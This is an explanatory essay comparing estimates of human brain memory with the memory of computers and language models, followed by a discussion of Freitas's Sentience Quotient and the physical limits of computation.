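In 2005 Kurzweil estimated the brain's memory in two ways, and the results differed by a factor of 100,000. He began with what experts know. A chess master has learned about 100,000 board positions, and Shakespeare used 29,000 words with close to 100,000 meanings, so Kurzweil took 10⁵ "chunks" as the knowledge of one field. He supposed that this is 1 per cent of everything a person knows, and that a chunk takes a million bits:

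10⁵ × 100 × 10⁶ = 10¹³ bits

He then counted connections, allowing 10,000 bits for the wiring and chemistry of each one, which gave 10¹⁴ × 10⁴ = 10¹⁸ bits.

Kurzweil's million bits is a lot for one chunk. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates that an English speaker learns about 12.5 million bits of information about the language. Almost all of it is the meanings of some 40,000 words and idioms, at about 300 bits each, while grammar takes only about 700 bits. At 300 bits per chunk, Kurzweil's ten million chunks would need 3 × 10⁹ bits, over 3,000 times less than the 10¹³ he allowed.

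The 10,000 bits per connection also seem too high. Besides its strength, a synapse carries information in its location, because the axon could have connected to a different cell. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* puts the upper limit on this information at the logarithm of the number of possible targets. Even if an axon could reach any of the brain's 86 billion neurons, the limit would be only log₂ (86 × 10⁹) ≈ 36 bits. A detailed description of a synapse can take much more space, but the size of that description doesn't measure how much the brain remembers. Nowinski (2024), for example, calculated in *On human nanoscale synaptome* the storage needed to record every synapse's two neurons, its position and its size.

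### Measuring a synapse

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured what Moravec had guessed. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a 6 by 6 by 5 micron block of rat hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms new memories. The block contained 449 synapses. Most synapses of this kind sit on spines, small knobs on the dendrite, and spines with larger heads have stronger synapses.

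To find out how precisely the brain sets these sizes, they looked for places where one axon connects twice to the same dendrite. Two such synapses have had the same signals on both sides, so if experience sets their strength precisely, they should match. In 17 pairs from three rats, the heads were nearly identical, typically varying by 8.3 per cent of their average volume. When one axon connected to two different dendrites, the variation was 39 per cent.

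The largest heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest. The number of sizes that one can tell apart within that range is

*N* = log 60 / log (1 + 2 × 0.083 × *z*)

where *z*, about 1.015, sets the spacing at which an observer would judge correctly 69 per cent of the time. This gives 26 sizes, and log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. If all 100 trillion synapses in a human brain were like these, they would hold 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 59 terabytes (a terabyte is a million megabytes). Moravec's guess was less than twice as high.

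This is the best direct test of his figure, but it comes from very few synapses, and its observer is right only 69 per cent of the time. A single spike also cannot read out 4.7 bits, because a synapse often releases no neurotransmitter when a spike arrives. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse with a one-in-ten chance of release would need about 1,300 spikes to average out this randomness, which takes 22 minutes at one spike per second.

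Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), some of them from the same group, reanalysed the rat data with a different method in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* and found 24 sizes and between 4.1 and 4.6 bits. But synapses elsewhere hold less. In the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus, *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* reports only 5 sizes, or 2 bits, rising to 10 sizes, or 3 bits, half an hour after stimulation that strengthens synapses. Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, collected measurements from several mammals and brain regions and found about 2 to 3 bits in a spine's volume.

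A larger map of the mouse visual cortex may reduce the figure further. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that synapse size there combines a binary state, roughly large or small, with graded variation. Two synapses between the same two neurons tended to be in the same state, but their graded variations were unrelated. If the graded part is mostly random drift, learning sets only about one bit per synapse, or 12.5 terabytes for a whole brain. The rat result can still be correct, because the paired synapses in that study were within a few microns of each other and may have shared local conditions.

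### Measuring what people remember

The psychologist Thomas Landauer measured human memory without considering synapses. Merkle (1988) explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* that Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and measured how much information came out at the far end. He analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or heard words and music, and then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple choice, so even a vague memory would help. Comparing the scores with those of people who had never encountered the material showed how much came from memory rather than guessing.

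A recognition-test score can be converted into bits. Someone who can pick out the one picture they have seen from among 1,000 must have kept at least log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits about it. Landauer estimated 10 to 14 bits for each picture. When he divided the bits people remembered by the time they had spent studying, he got about two bits per second for every kind of material. Seventy years of sixteen-hour days contain about 1.5 billion seconds, so a lifetime at that rate gives around 3 billion bits. Landauer's own total was on the order of 10⁹ bits, less than a compact disc holds.

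| Estimate | What it counts | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, from connections | 10,000 bits per connection | 10¹⁸ |
| Moravec | One byte per synapse | 8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Bartol and colleagues' measurement | 4.7 bits per synapse | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Mouse cortex, two-way choice only | 1 bit per synapse | 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil, from chunks | A million bits for each of ten million chunks | 10¹³ |
| Landauer | What people show they remember in tests | 10⁹ |
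| Mollica and Piantadosi | Knowledge of one language | 1.25 × 10⁷ |

### Why the synapses seem to hold so much more

Bartol and colleagues' figure for synapses is almost half a million times Landauer's figure for recall. Part of the difference arises because Landauer tested people only on facts, pictures and sounds they had studied briefly. He did not test abilities such as riding a bicycle, recognising objects from any angle, or understanding speech in a noisy room, which occupy a large part of the brain. Filling 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits in a lifetime would take about 300,000 bits per second. The eyes alone send the brain around 10 million bits per second, which is enough, although people could later report almost none of that information.

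A network also cannot recall all the information its connections could hold. In a model that the physicist John Hopfield published in 1982, each of *n* neurons connects to all the others, and the network stores patterns of *n* bits by adjusting the connections. It can store only about 0.14*n* patterns before interference between them makes recall unreliable. That is about 0.14*n*² bits in about *n*² connections, or 0.14 bits per connection, even though each connection can take many different strengths. Other networks do somewhat better, but nobody knows the figure for a brain. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* notes that there has been no established way to calculate the information in a network's connections, whereas the theory for information in neurons' firing is well developed.

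The brain probably also stores the same information many times. Its neurons are noisy and its synapses form and disappear, so a memory that depended on a few of them would soon be lost. All of these explanations are plausible, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

The figures measure different things. Copying a particular brain requires storing its synapses, which takes at least tens of terabytes. A machine needs far less memory if it only has to know as many facts as a person does. Merkle concluded in 1988 that a device with human abilities might need little more hardware than already existed, if anyone knew how to organise it.

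Either amount is easy to store today. Five 24-terabyte hard disks can hold Moravec's 10¹⁴ bytes, and the American supercomputer El Capitan has about fifty times that much working memory.

### Getting at what is stored

Reading one of those disks from beginning to end takes about a day, which is far too slow for thinking. Synapses have no such delay, but Kurt Kleiner explains in Discover that in most computers, moving data between memory and processor limits speed and uses energy. A processor's memory bandwidth is the amount of data it can read from or write to memory each second.

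| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth per second | Time to read it all once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 64 gigabytes | About 90 gigabytes | 0.7 seconds |
| Nvidia RTX 5080 | 16 gigabytes | 960 gigabytes | 17 milliseconds |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 gigabytes | 3,350 gigabytes | 24 milliseconds |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 288 gigabytes | About 22,000 gigabytes | 13 milliseconds |
| Large hard disk | 24,000 gigabytes | About 0.28 gigabytes | 24 hours |

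This limit slows language models. A language model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and in the standard design it uses all of them for each token (a word or part of a word) that it produces. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each runs on an H100. At 3,350 gigabytes per second, reading the parameters takes about 21 milliseconds, so the model can produce at most 48 tokens per second for one user. The arithmetic, two operations per parameter, takes only about 0.14 milliseconds, so the processor would be idle over 99 per cent of the time. Companies avoid much of this idle time by answering many users at once, so that one reading of the parameters serves them all.

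The brain's equivalent of memory bandwidth is surprisingly low. If each synapse receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes per second, the range Carlsmith used, and each spike draws on 4.7 bits, then 100 trillion synapses deliver between 6 and 59 terabytes per second. One to three Rubin processors could match that, though storing the synapses' data would take about 200. This comparison overstates the machine's performance, because a processor reaches full bandwidth only when it reads long runs of neighbouring data, and the data for the synapses that a spike reaches could be anywhere in memory.

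Some engineers are trying to build chips that work more like synapses. Kleiner describes the memristor, a component whose electrical resistance depends on the currents that have passed through it. In a simple version, a voltage pushes charged atoms from one layer of material into another, which changes how well the second layer conducts. The resistance stores a number, and passing a current through the memristor performs a calculation with that number, so no data has to move. Some companies sell memristors for artificial intelligence, but most machines still keep their data on separate memory chips.

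### The shortage of 2026

Kurzweil assumed in his forecasts that memory would keep getting cheaper. In 2005 he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹³ bits of working memory by about 2018. That much memory cost roughly $10,000 in 2018, about ten times his forecast. He also wrote that this memory would be millions of times faster than the brain's, but fetching a stored value from a separate chip is only about 10,000 times faster.

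Since then, demand from data centres has reversed the trend, at least for now. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that makers of DRAM, the usual working memory, earned 369 per cent more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while shipping only about 4 per cent more. The average price must therefore have been about 4.5 times as high. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will account for 47 per cent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027.

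Memory prices may take some time to fall. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expect the leading manufacturers to supply 30 to 50 per cent less over the next two or three quarters. TrendForce expects price rises to slow during 2027 but does not forecast a fall, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). TrendForce also expects the newest high-bandwidth memory, the kind on a Rubin processor, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. At that price, enough memory to hold 4.7 bits for each of 100 trillion synapses would cost $1.4 million to $2.6 million, excluding processors.

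A shortage is a reason not to assume that the price of memory will fall on schedule, even though new factories may bring it down again. It provides little evidence about what physics allows.

### Dense but slow: storage in DNA

DNA can store data far more densely than any memory chip. It is a chain of four kinds of unit, so each unit can hold up to two bits. In 2017 Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski encoded about two megabytes of files in DNA, including a computer operating system and a short film, and recovered them without error. Their method could store 215 million gigabytes per gram, tens of thousands of times more than the best flash memory cards. At that density, Moravec's 10¹⁴ bytes would fit in half a milligram of DNA.

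Storing data in DNA and reading it back is expensive and slow. Erlich and Zielinski paid about $7,000 to have the DNA made and $2,000 to read it. In 2019 researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington built a machine that wrote and read DNA automatically, and it took 21 hours to store and retrieve the word "hello". Much of that time went into chemical reactions that could run on many strands at once, so larger files would not take proportionately longer. Still, DNA suits archives that people seldom open and cannot replace working memory.

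DNA can also last much longer than hard disks, which often fail within a decade. Scientists have read DNA fragments from mammoth teeth more than a million years old. But brains do not seem to store what they learn in DNA.

### What people keep and lose

People can keep only a few items in mind at once. The psychologist George Miller suggested a limit of about seven in 1956, but Nelson Cowan argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) that it is three to five. The items are chunks, so their size depends on what a person already knows. A chess master can remember a whole group of pieces as one chunk, while a beginner has to remember each piece.

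Long-term memory lasts much longer, but how much longer depends on the material and the test. In *How Much Do People Forget?* (2010), a review of learning experiments, Thalheimer found that people forgot between 0 and 94 per cent of what they had learned. Even in tests given three days to a week after learning, the losses ranged from 2 to 89 per cent. In 1984 Harry Bahrick tested 733 people on Spanish they had learned at school, and found that they lost much of it in the first few years and then hardly any more for about 25 years.

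The memories people keep are partly reconstructions. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" or "hit" each other. The film showed no broken glass, but a week later 32 per cent of those who had heard "smashed" remembered seeing some, compared with 14 per cent of those who had heard "hit".

The physical basis of memory also changes. Karbowski and Urban note that small spines can vanish within days, though large ones can last for months or years. Vaidya, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Formation of an expanding memory representation in the hippocampus*, followed the same neurons in mice for a week as the animals learned a task. These neurons fire when a mouse is in a particular place, and each day more of them fired in the same place as before. Yet even the stable ones showed signs of new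 synaptic change in every session, so the brain seems to rebuild a lasting memory with each use.

A computer's working memory also needs rebuilding. DRAM stores each bit as a small charge that leaks away, so the chip has to restore every charge many times a second. Because a bit has only two possible values, restoring it removes the error completely. But a synapse's strength is graded, so small errors can build up over many rebuildings.

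According to Slashdot's *Kurzweil* (2012), Kurzweil told an audience that people have filled their neocortex, the brain's outer layer, by the age of 20 and can then learn new things only by reusing it. Adults plainly go on learning, and nobody has shown that the cortex fills up at a particular age. But there is some truth in the idea of reuse. Barrett and van Rossum (2008) explain in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* that when synapses have a limited number of strengths, new memories automatically overwrite old ones.

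### What language models keep and lose

A language model's parameters play much the same role as synapse strengths, and researchers can measure how much information they store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. They measured how many fewer bits were needed to record the strings with the model's help. This saving rose as they used more strings, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

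Each parameter took up 16 bits, so the models could use less than a quarter of their physical storage. Doubling the size of each parameter to 32 bits raised its capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits. Usable memory is therefore smaller than physical memory in machines too, but by a factor of four or eight rather than half a million.

The number of bits a model stores per parameter depends on the task. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li tested models on invented facts and found that they stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, provided that each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives about 0.8 bits for a task with random labels.

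At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, can hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks, and it is 14 times Landauer's figure for a human lifetime. A model with a trillion parameters could hold 2 × 10¹² bits, which is 2,000 times Landauer's figure but only about 1/200 of Bartol and colleagues' figure for the brain's synapses. Machines can therefore hold far more factual knowledge than a person, even if their physical storage is smaller than the brain's.

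But a model does not keep an exact record of its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 0.002 bits per token. They found that once the training text exceeds a model's capacity, the model memorises less about particular passages and learns more about general patterns. Like a person, it then has to reconstruct many details and can get them wrong.

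A model can also use the text it is currently processing, called its context, which can be a million tokens long in many current models. This is far more than four chunks, but it is more like having a pile of open books than holding ideas in mind. A long context also needs a lot of memory, because the model stores a set of numbers for every earlier token. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, needs about 0.33 megabytes per token, or 42 gigabytes for its full context of 128,000 tokens. At a million tokens, this design would need more memory than a Rubin processor has. Newer designs store less for each token.

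Training a neural network on a new task can damage its old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to numbers and then trained it to add two, and it quickly lost the ability to add one. This happens because the new training changes the same parameters that hold the old skill. Engineers reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training or by leaving most parameters unchanged. They can also save the model beforehand and restore it if the training goes wrong, which nobody can do with a brain.

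Most companies avoid the problem by fixing a model's parameters before releasing it. The model then keeps its skills and can take notes to read later, but it does not learn from use the way people do all day.

### Copying what a machine has learned

Moravec pointed out that every animal has to learn for itself, but engineers can copy what one robot has learned into others. Engineers had spent months or years training the speech programs of the 1990s, yet each customer's copy came fully trained. He expected factories to train robots on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times more powerful than anything a robot could carry, and then copy the results into many cheaper machines. Language models work much the same way. A company trains a model once, on thousands of processors, and then runs identical copies for millions of users. It may also train a smaller model to imitate the large one.

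Kurzweil (2020) writes in *celebrating*, a selection of his essays, that he cannot download his knowledge of French to another person, "but machines can." Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that a child takes 18 years to learn 12.5 million bits about a language. An ordinary fast network connection carries that many bits in about a hundredth of a second.

Copying French by itself would be harder than the example implies. A model's knowledge of French is spread across parameters that it also uses for English, arithmetic and everything else, so engineers usually can't extract it and insert it into a model of a different design. They can easily copy the whole model, or a set of changes made to a model that the receiving machine already has. Otherwise, they have to teach the second model by training it on examples produced by the first, which is still faster than teaching a person in school.

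The machine's most secure advantage in memory is that what it has learned can be copied to another machine. Nobody can read the strengths of all the synapses in a living brain, and no two brains have the same wiring, so a list of one person's synapse strengths would be useless in another person's brain. Genetic engineers might one day produce people who remember more and forget less, but each of those people would still have to learn French individually.

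## Freitas's Sentience Quotient and the physical limits of computing

Unlike figures for speed and memory, Freitas's Sentience Quotient, or SQ, takes mass into account. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, while the supercomputers that simulate networks of similar size fill large halls. Freitas used the SQ to compare people, plants and computers with the highest value that physics might allow.

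### How the scale works

If a brain processes *I* bits per second and has a mass of *M* kilograms, then

SQ = log₁₀ (*I* / *M*)

Each extra point of Sentience Quotient means ten times as many bits per second per kilogram. Freitas divided the processing rate by mass because signals cross a lighter brain in less time and heat escapes from it more easily.

For the bottom of the scale, Freitas imagined a single neuron as heavy as the universe, about 10⁵² kilograms, that takes the age of the universe, about 10¹⁸ seconds, to process one bit. Its rate is 10⁻¹⁸ bits per second, and dividing that by its mass gives 10⁻⁷⁰. The other values come from the same division.

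| System | Bits per second | Mass in kilograms | SQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron as heavy as the universe | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁵² | −70 |
| Venus flytrap | 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | +1 to +2 |
| Human neuron | 1,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ | +13 |
| Superconducting gate (Josephson junction) | 10¹¹ | 10⁻¹² | +23 |
| Bremermann's limit | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 1 | +50 |

The Venus flytrap shuts only after two touches within about 20 seconds, and Freitas put its peak information-processing rate at one bit per second. Most plants react over hours, so he gave them a Sentience Quotient of around −2.

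Only the upper end of Freitas's scale, +50, is supposed to be a limit set by the laws of nature. The lower end, −70, is the rating of the worst brain he could think of, and a lump of matter that processes nothing would rank below it.

### Bremermann's argument

Hans Bremermann of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed the upper limit in 1962. A machine must represent each bit by something physical, which he called a marker, and he took energy levels as the most efficient markers. A machine of mass *m* has at most the energy *mc*² available for them, where *c* is the speed of light.

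He then used Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. As he read it, a measurement that lasts a time *T* cannot determine an energy more finely than *h*/*T*, where *h* is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Each marker therefore needs at least that much energy, and the machine can have at most *mc*²*T*/*h* of them. It reads them all once in every period *T*, so *T* cancels out:

rate = *mc*² / *h* ≈ 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for one kilogram

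Principia Cybernetica Web's *Bremermann's Limit* gives Bremermann's own rounded figure of 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram and adds that the mass must include the power supply.

Bremermann called this limit a conjecture. Unlike Freitas, he applied it to problems with too many possibilities to search. A computer as heavy as the Earth, running at his limit for ten billion years, would process fewer than 10⁹³ bits, but chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves. He concluded that faster machines alone would never solve such problems and that programmers would need better methods.

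Physicists soon criticized Bremermann's use of the uncertainty principle. Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm had already shown in 1961 that a precise measurement of energy need not take a long time. According to the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017), the physicist Jacob Bekenstein also found that Bremermann had wrongly treated the noise in a communication channel as quantum uncertainty in energy. Bekenstein instead derived a similar limit from thermodynamics and the speed of light. In *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information* (1990), Bekenstein and Schiffer judged Bremermann's work "vindicated to some extent", but as a limit on sending information. They left computing aside because they thought its relation to communication was too poorly understood.

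### From measuring energy to changing state

In 1998, the physicists Margolus and Levitin avoided the problem of measurement in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* by asking how quickly a system can change into a state perfectly distinguishable from its present one. A bit flipping from 0 to 1 is one such change.

A quantum state is a mixture of components with different energies *Eₙ*, in proportions *pₙ* that add up to 1. Each component rotates like the hand of a clock, at a rate proportional to its energy. The overlap between the first state and the state after a time *t* is

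*S*(*t*) = Σ *pₙ* *e*^(−2π*i* *Eₙt*/*h*)

The overlap starts at 1 and is zero when the two states are perfectly distinguishable. For any *x* of zero or more, cos *x* is at least 1 − (2/π)(*x* + sin *x*). If one applies this to every component and writes *E* for the average energy above the lowest possible state, it follows that

Re *S* ≥ 1 − 4*Et*/*h* + (2/π) Im *S*

When *S* is zero, its real part Re *S* and imaginary part Im *S* are also zero. That leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4*Et*/*h*, so the change takes at least *h*/4*E*. A system that flips between two states can change this fast. One that runs through a long series of different states needs twice as long for each step, so each extra joule adds at most 3 × 10³³ steps per second.

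Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) applied the faster rate to an imaginary "ultimate laptop" of one kilogram and one litre. If all its mass were available as energy, it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

| Argument | What it limits | Formula | Per second for 1 kg | SQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bremermann | Bits processed | *mc*²/*h* | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 50.1 |
| Margolus and Levitin, long series | Distinguishable states | 2*mc*²/*h* | 2.7 × 10⁵⁰ | 50.4 |
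| Lloyd | Logical operations | 4*mc*²/*h* | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 50.7 |
| Bekenstein | Bits communicated | 2π²*mc*²/(*h* ln 2) | 3.9 × 10⁵¹ | 51.6 |

Freitas's upper limit of +50 therefore stays almost the same, although the argument he borrowed for it no longer holds. Researchers looking for signs of extraterrestrial technology still use such limits. For example, *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) lists both Bremermann's limit and Margolus and Levitin's.

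Even the corrected limit does not follow from energy alone. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, described a quantum computer whose state spreads like a wave over many steps of its program at once. The longer the program, the lower the wave's energy can be. The wave passes through only about three perfectly distinguishable states, however many steps the program has. Margolus and Levitin's theorem still holds, but it limits the number of distinguishable states, and Jordan's computer takes many logical steps for each of them. *A Margolus-Levitin speed limit for observables* (2026) accepts the conclusion that average energy alone does not limit computing speed.

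Jordan did not expect unlimited speed in practice. No one knows whether such a computer could survive noise, and its speed would again be limited if bits can be packed only so densely and signals can travel only so fast. Light takes about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds to cross the 0.2 nanometres between neighbouring atoms in a solid, so two such atoms can exchange at most about 10¹⁸ signals per second. Gravity also limits machines that take one step at a time, because light must cross the machine during each step, and a machine that is too small for its mass collapses into a black hole. *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics* (2009) puts the maximum for these machines at about 10⁴³ bits per second, whatever their mass.

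### Why the ceiling does not guide engineers

The figure of 10⁵⁰ assumes that a computer can use all of its mass-energy, *mc*², so it is a poor standard for judging real computers. A kilogram of coal has a mass-energy of 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, but burning it releases only about 3 × 10⁷.

Lloyd calculated that if his laptop used all its energy, with its memory full, it would be a plasma at about 590 million degrees, which he compared to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also have to get rid of its errors as heat. Even if fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong, this would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. He warned that engineers may never reach the limit, however ingenious they are.

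He suggested about 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram for matter that stays in its ordinary form. This assumes that each of some 10²⁵ atomic nuclei stores a bit and flips it 10¹⁵ times a second. Requiring that the computer not explode therefore removes ten of the points between people and the top of Freitas's scale. The estimate doesn't account for how anyone would control the nuclei or get data in and out. At 10¹² bits per second, reading just 10²³ bits one after another would take over 3,000 years.

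*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) explains that quantum computers run at the quantum speed limit if one counts only the energy of the interactions that carry out their operations. *Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit* (2025) reports that operations on one of IBM's superconducting processors seem to come close to this limit. But the interaction energy is a tiny fraction of the processor's *mc*², so these machines are far below an SQ of 50.

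*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) distinguishes loose limits from tight ones and suggests that engineers' difficulties with new technologies may point to limits nobody has identified yet. Bremermann's limit is extremely loose. It rules out a few machines, but the gap between it and the brain is not evidence that anyone can build a machine that falls between them.

### Two values for a human being

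Freitas gave human beings an SQ of about 10 in his 1979 manuscript and 13 in 1984. The 1984 figure is for a single neuron. The table scales it up to the manuscript's 10 billion neurons, which leaves the SQ unchanged.

| | 1979 | 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| Connections per neuron | 1,000 | Not counted |
| Bits per second for each | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reduction for redundancy | 10,000 times | None |
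| Total bits per second | 10¹² | 10¹³ |
| Mass | 100 kg, the whole body | 1 kg, the neurons alone |
| SQ | 10 | 13 |

Two of the three extra points come from using the mass of the neurons instead of the mass of the body. The third comes from leaving out the connections and the redundancy. The 1979 definition divides by the mass a creature needs for its processing. A brain needs a heart and lungs, but much of the body would be there even if the creature did not think.

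Modern measurements lower the 1984 value. With 86 billion neurons in 1.4 kilograms, each neuron's share of the brain is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ kilograms, a sixth of what Freitas assumed. The smaller mass raises the quotient, but neurons send far less than 1,000 bits per second, which lowers it by more. In 1998 Steven Strong and colleagues found that a motion-detecting neuron in a fly's visual system sends up to 90 bits per second. Sensory neurons often carry between one and three bits per spike. The table uses two bits per spike and a body mass of 70 kilograms.

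| Average spikes per second | Whole brain, bits per second | SQ, brain alone | SQ, whole body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 10.1 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 11.1 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹² | 12.1 | 10.4 |

These values include only the signals that neurons send to one another. Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s also includes the operations that combine incoming signals, and at 16 bits per operation it gives the brain an SQ of about 16. The choice of what to count therefore affects the SQ more than the measurements do.

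### Two old computers and a new one

Freitas gave the Apple II home computer +5 and the Cray-1 supercomputer about +9, without showing his calculations. The Apple II weighed about 5 kilograms. Its processor handled 8 bits at a time and completed roughly 300,000 instructions per second, or 2.4 million bits per second. These figures give an SQ of 5.7, close to his +5.

His value for the Cray-1 is much harder to reproduce. The machine could perform 160 million operations per second on 64-bit numbers, which is 10¹⁰ bits per second, and it weighed about 5 tonnes with its cooling. Its SQ was therefore 6.3, and Freitas's figure overstates its processing rate per kilogram by a factor of about 500. Counting each of its few hundred thousand logic gates at 80 million ticks per second does give a value between 9 and 10. But the same method would put the Apple II above 8, so neither way of counting gives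 both of his values.

Nvidia's B200, an AI processor that went on sale in 2024, performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers and four times as fast on 4-bit numbers, so it processes about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ bits per second at all three sizes. Its two pieces of silicon together weigh about 3 grams. Nvidia's DGX B200 server, which contains eight of these processors with their memory, fans and power supplies, weighs 142 kilograms.

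| System | Bits per second | Mass | SQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, silicon alone | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 3 grams | 19.1 |
| DGX B200 server | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 142 kg | 15.3 |
| Brain alone, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 kg | 16.1 |
| Whole body, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 70 kg | 14.4 |

Including the mass of the cooling, power supply and the rest of the server lowers the processor's Sentience Quotient by almost four points, a factor of about 6,000. Rubin, the processor's 2026 successor, is about 3.5 times as fast in the arithmetic used for training, which adds only half a point.

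Silicon alone scores three points higher than a brain alone. Comparing the server with the body is fairer, because each includes what keeps the processor running, and the server scores only one point higher. Carlsmith's range for the brain could move the body's value by two points in either direction, so it is unclear which is ahead. The Cray-1 scored about eight points lower than the body on the same measure, so machines have improved greatly since 1984.

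Freitas's SQ of +23 for a superconducting gate also ignores support equipment, and such gates work only within a few degrees of absolute zero. By his method, ordinary silicon has nearly reached that value. The B200 has 208 billion transistors, or roughly 50 billion gates. If every gate changed state two billion times per second, the silicon would have an SQ of 22.5, though in practice most gates are idle at any moment.

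In a footnote to the 1979 manuscript, Freitas also took the smallest possible cell to be about 40 nanometres wide and concluded that no purely biological intelligence could have an SQ much above 20. This is the closest he came to claiming a permanent lead for machines. His limit is probably too high, since channel noise makes axons unreliable below about 100 nanometres. His scale therefore supports a permanent lead for machines at the level of single components.

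### What the number leaves out

A honeybee's brain weighs about a milligram and has nearly a million neurons. If each sends as many bits per second as a human neuron does, the bee's SQ is about one point higher than ours. Freitas knew that animals with neurons have similar scores, and found this interesting. But a scale on which bees and people score about the same does not measure intelligence. Because SQ is a ratio, it ignores total size, so a single neuron scores as high as a whole brain made of such neurons.

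The SQ also leaves out organisation. Cutting every connection in a brain would not change its neurons' mass or maximum firing rate. Similarly, a server has the same SQ whether it runs a language model or adds up random numbers. Freitas warned that a brain with a high score could still be stupid if it was badly programmed, badly designed or very small, but those exceptions include most of what makes one mind cleverer than another.

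A machine's SQ has little to do with its memory. Lloyd's laptop could store about 10³¹ bits in a volume of one litre. Compressed into a black hole, it could store only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, but its maximum speed, and therefore its SQ, would be the same. SQ also leaves out the power a machine draws and Landauer's limit, the minimum heat that erasing a bit releases.

The name suggests that SQ measures feeling, and at least one reader took it that way. In December 1999 the economist Robin Hanson asked in an email discussion what it feels like to be a rock, a star or a plant. Robert Bradbury (1999), in *Sentience Quotient*, replied that Freitas had taken a first step towards an answer, since feelings could be quantified to the degree that they were the same thing as SQ. He guessed an SQ of 4 to 6 for a plant and 15 to 20 for a "Matrioshka Brain", an imagined computer that surrounds a star and runs on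 all its light. He also thought that values above 20 would require computing with particles such as single electrons or photons, and that it would be "cheating" not to count the equipment that controls them.

Hanson (1999), in *Re: Sentience Quotient*, replied that even a perfect table of SQ values would not show what it feels like to be a rock. He also doubted that anyone could objectively assign a rock a number of bits per second.

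Hanson was right on both points. A kilogram of rock has about 10²⁵ atoms, each vibrating some 10¹³ times per second. The rock has an SQ of 38 if every vibration counts as a bit, but none if only useful processing counts. The SQ of plants also depends on what counts as processing. Bradbury's values are at least a million times higher than Freitas's because Bradbury counted moving fluids and switching genes, while Freitas counted visible responses. However, Bradbury's remark about cheating was sound, and it applies to Freitas's superconducting gate.

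### The proposed communication gap

Freitas suggested that two beings whose SQs differ too much may be unable to have a meaningful conversation. People have great difficulty communicating with apes and dolphins, which he placed at most a few points from humans. He thought messages across a gap of ten points or more could not mean much, giving the example of a gardener "communicating" with a plant by watering it.

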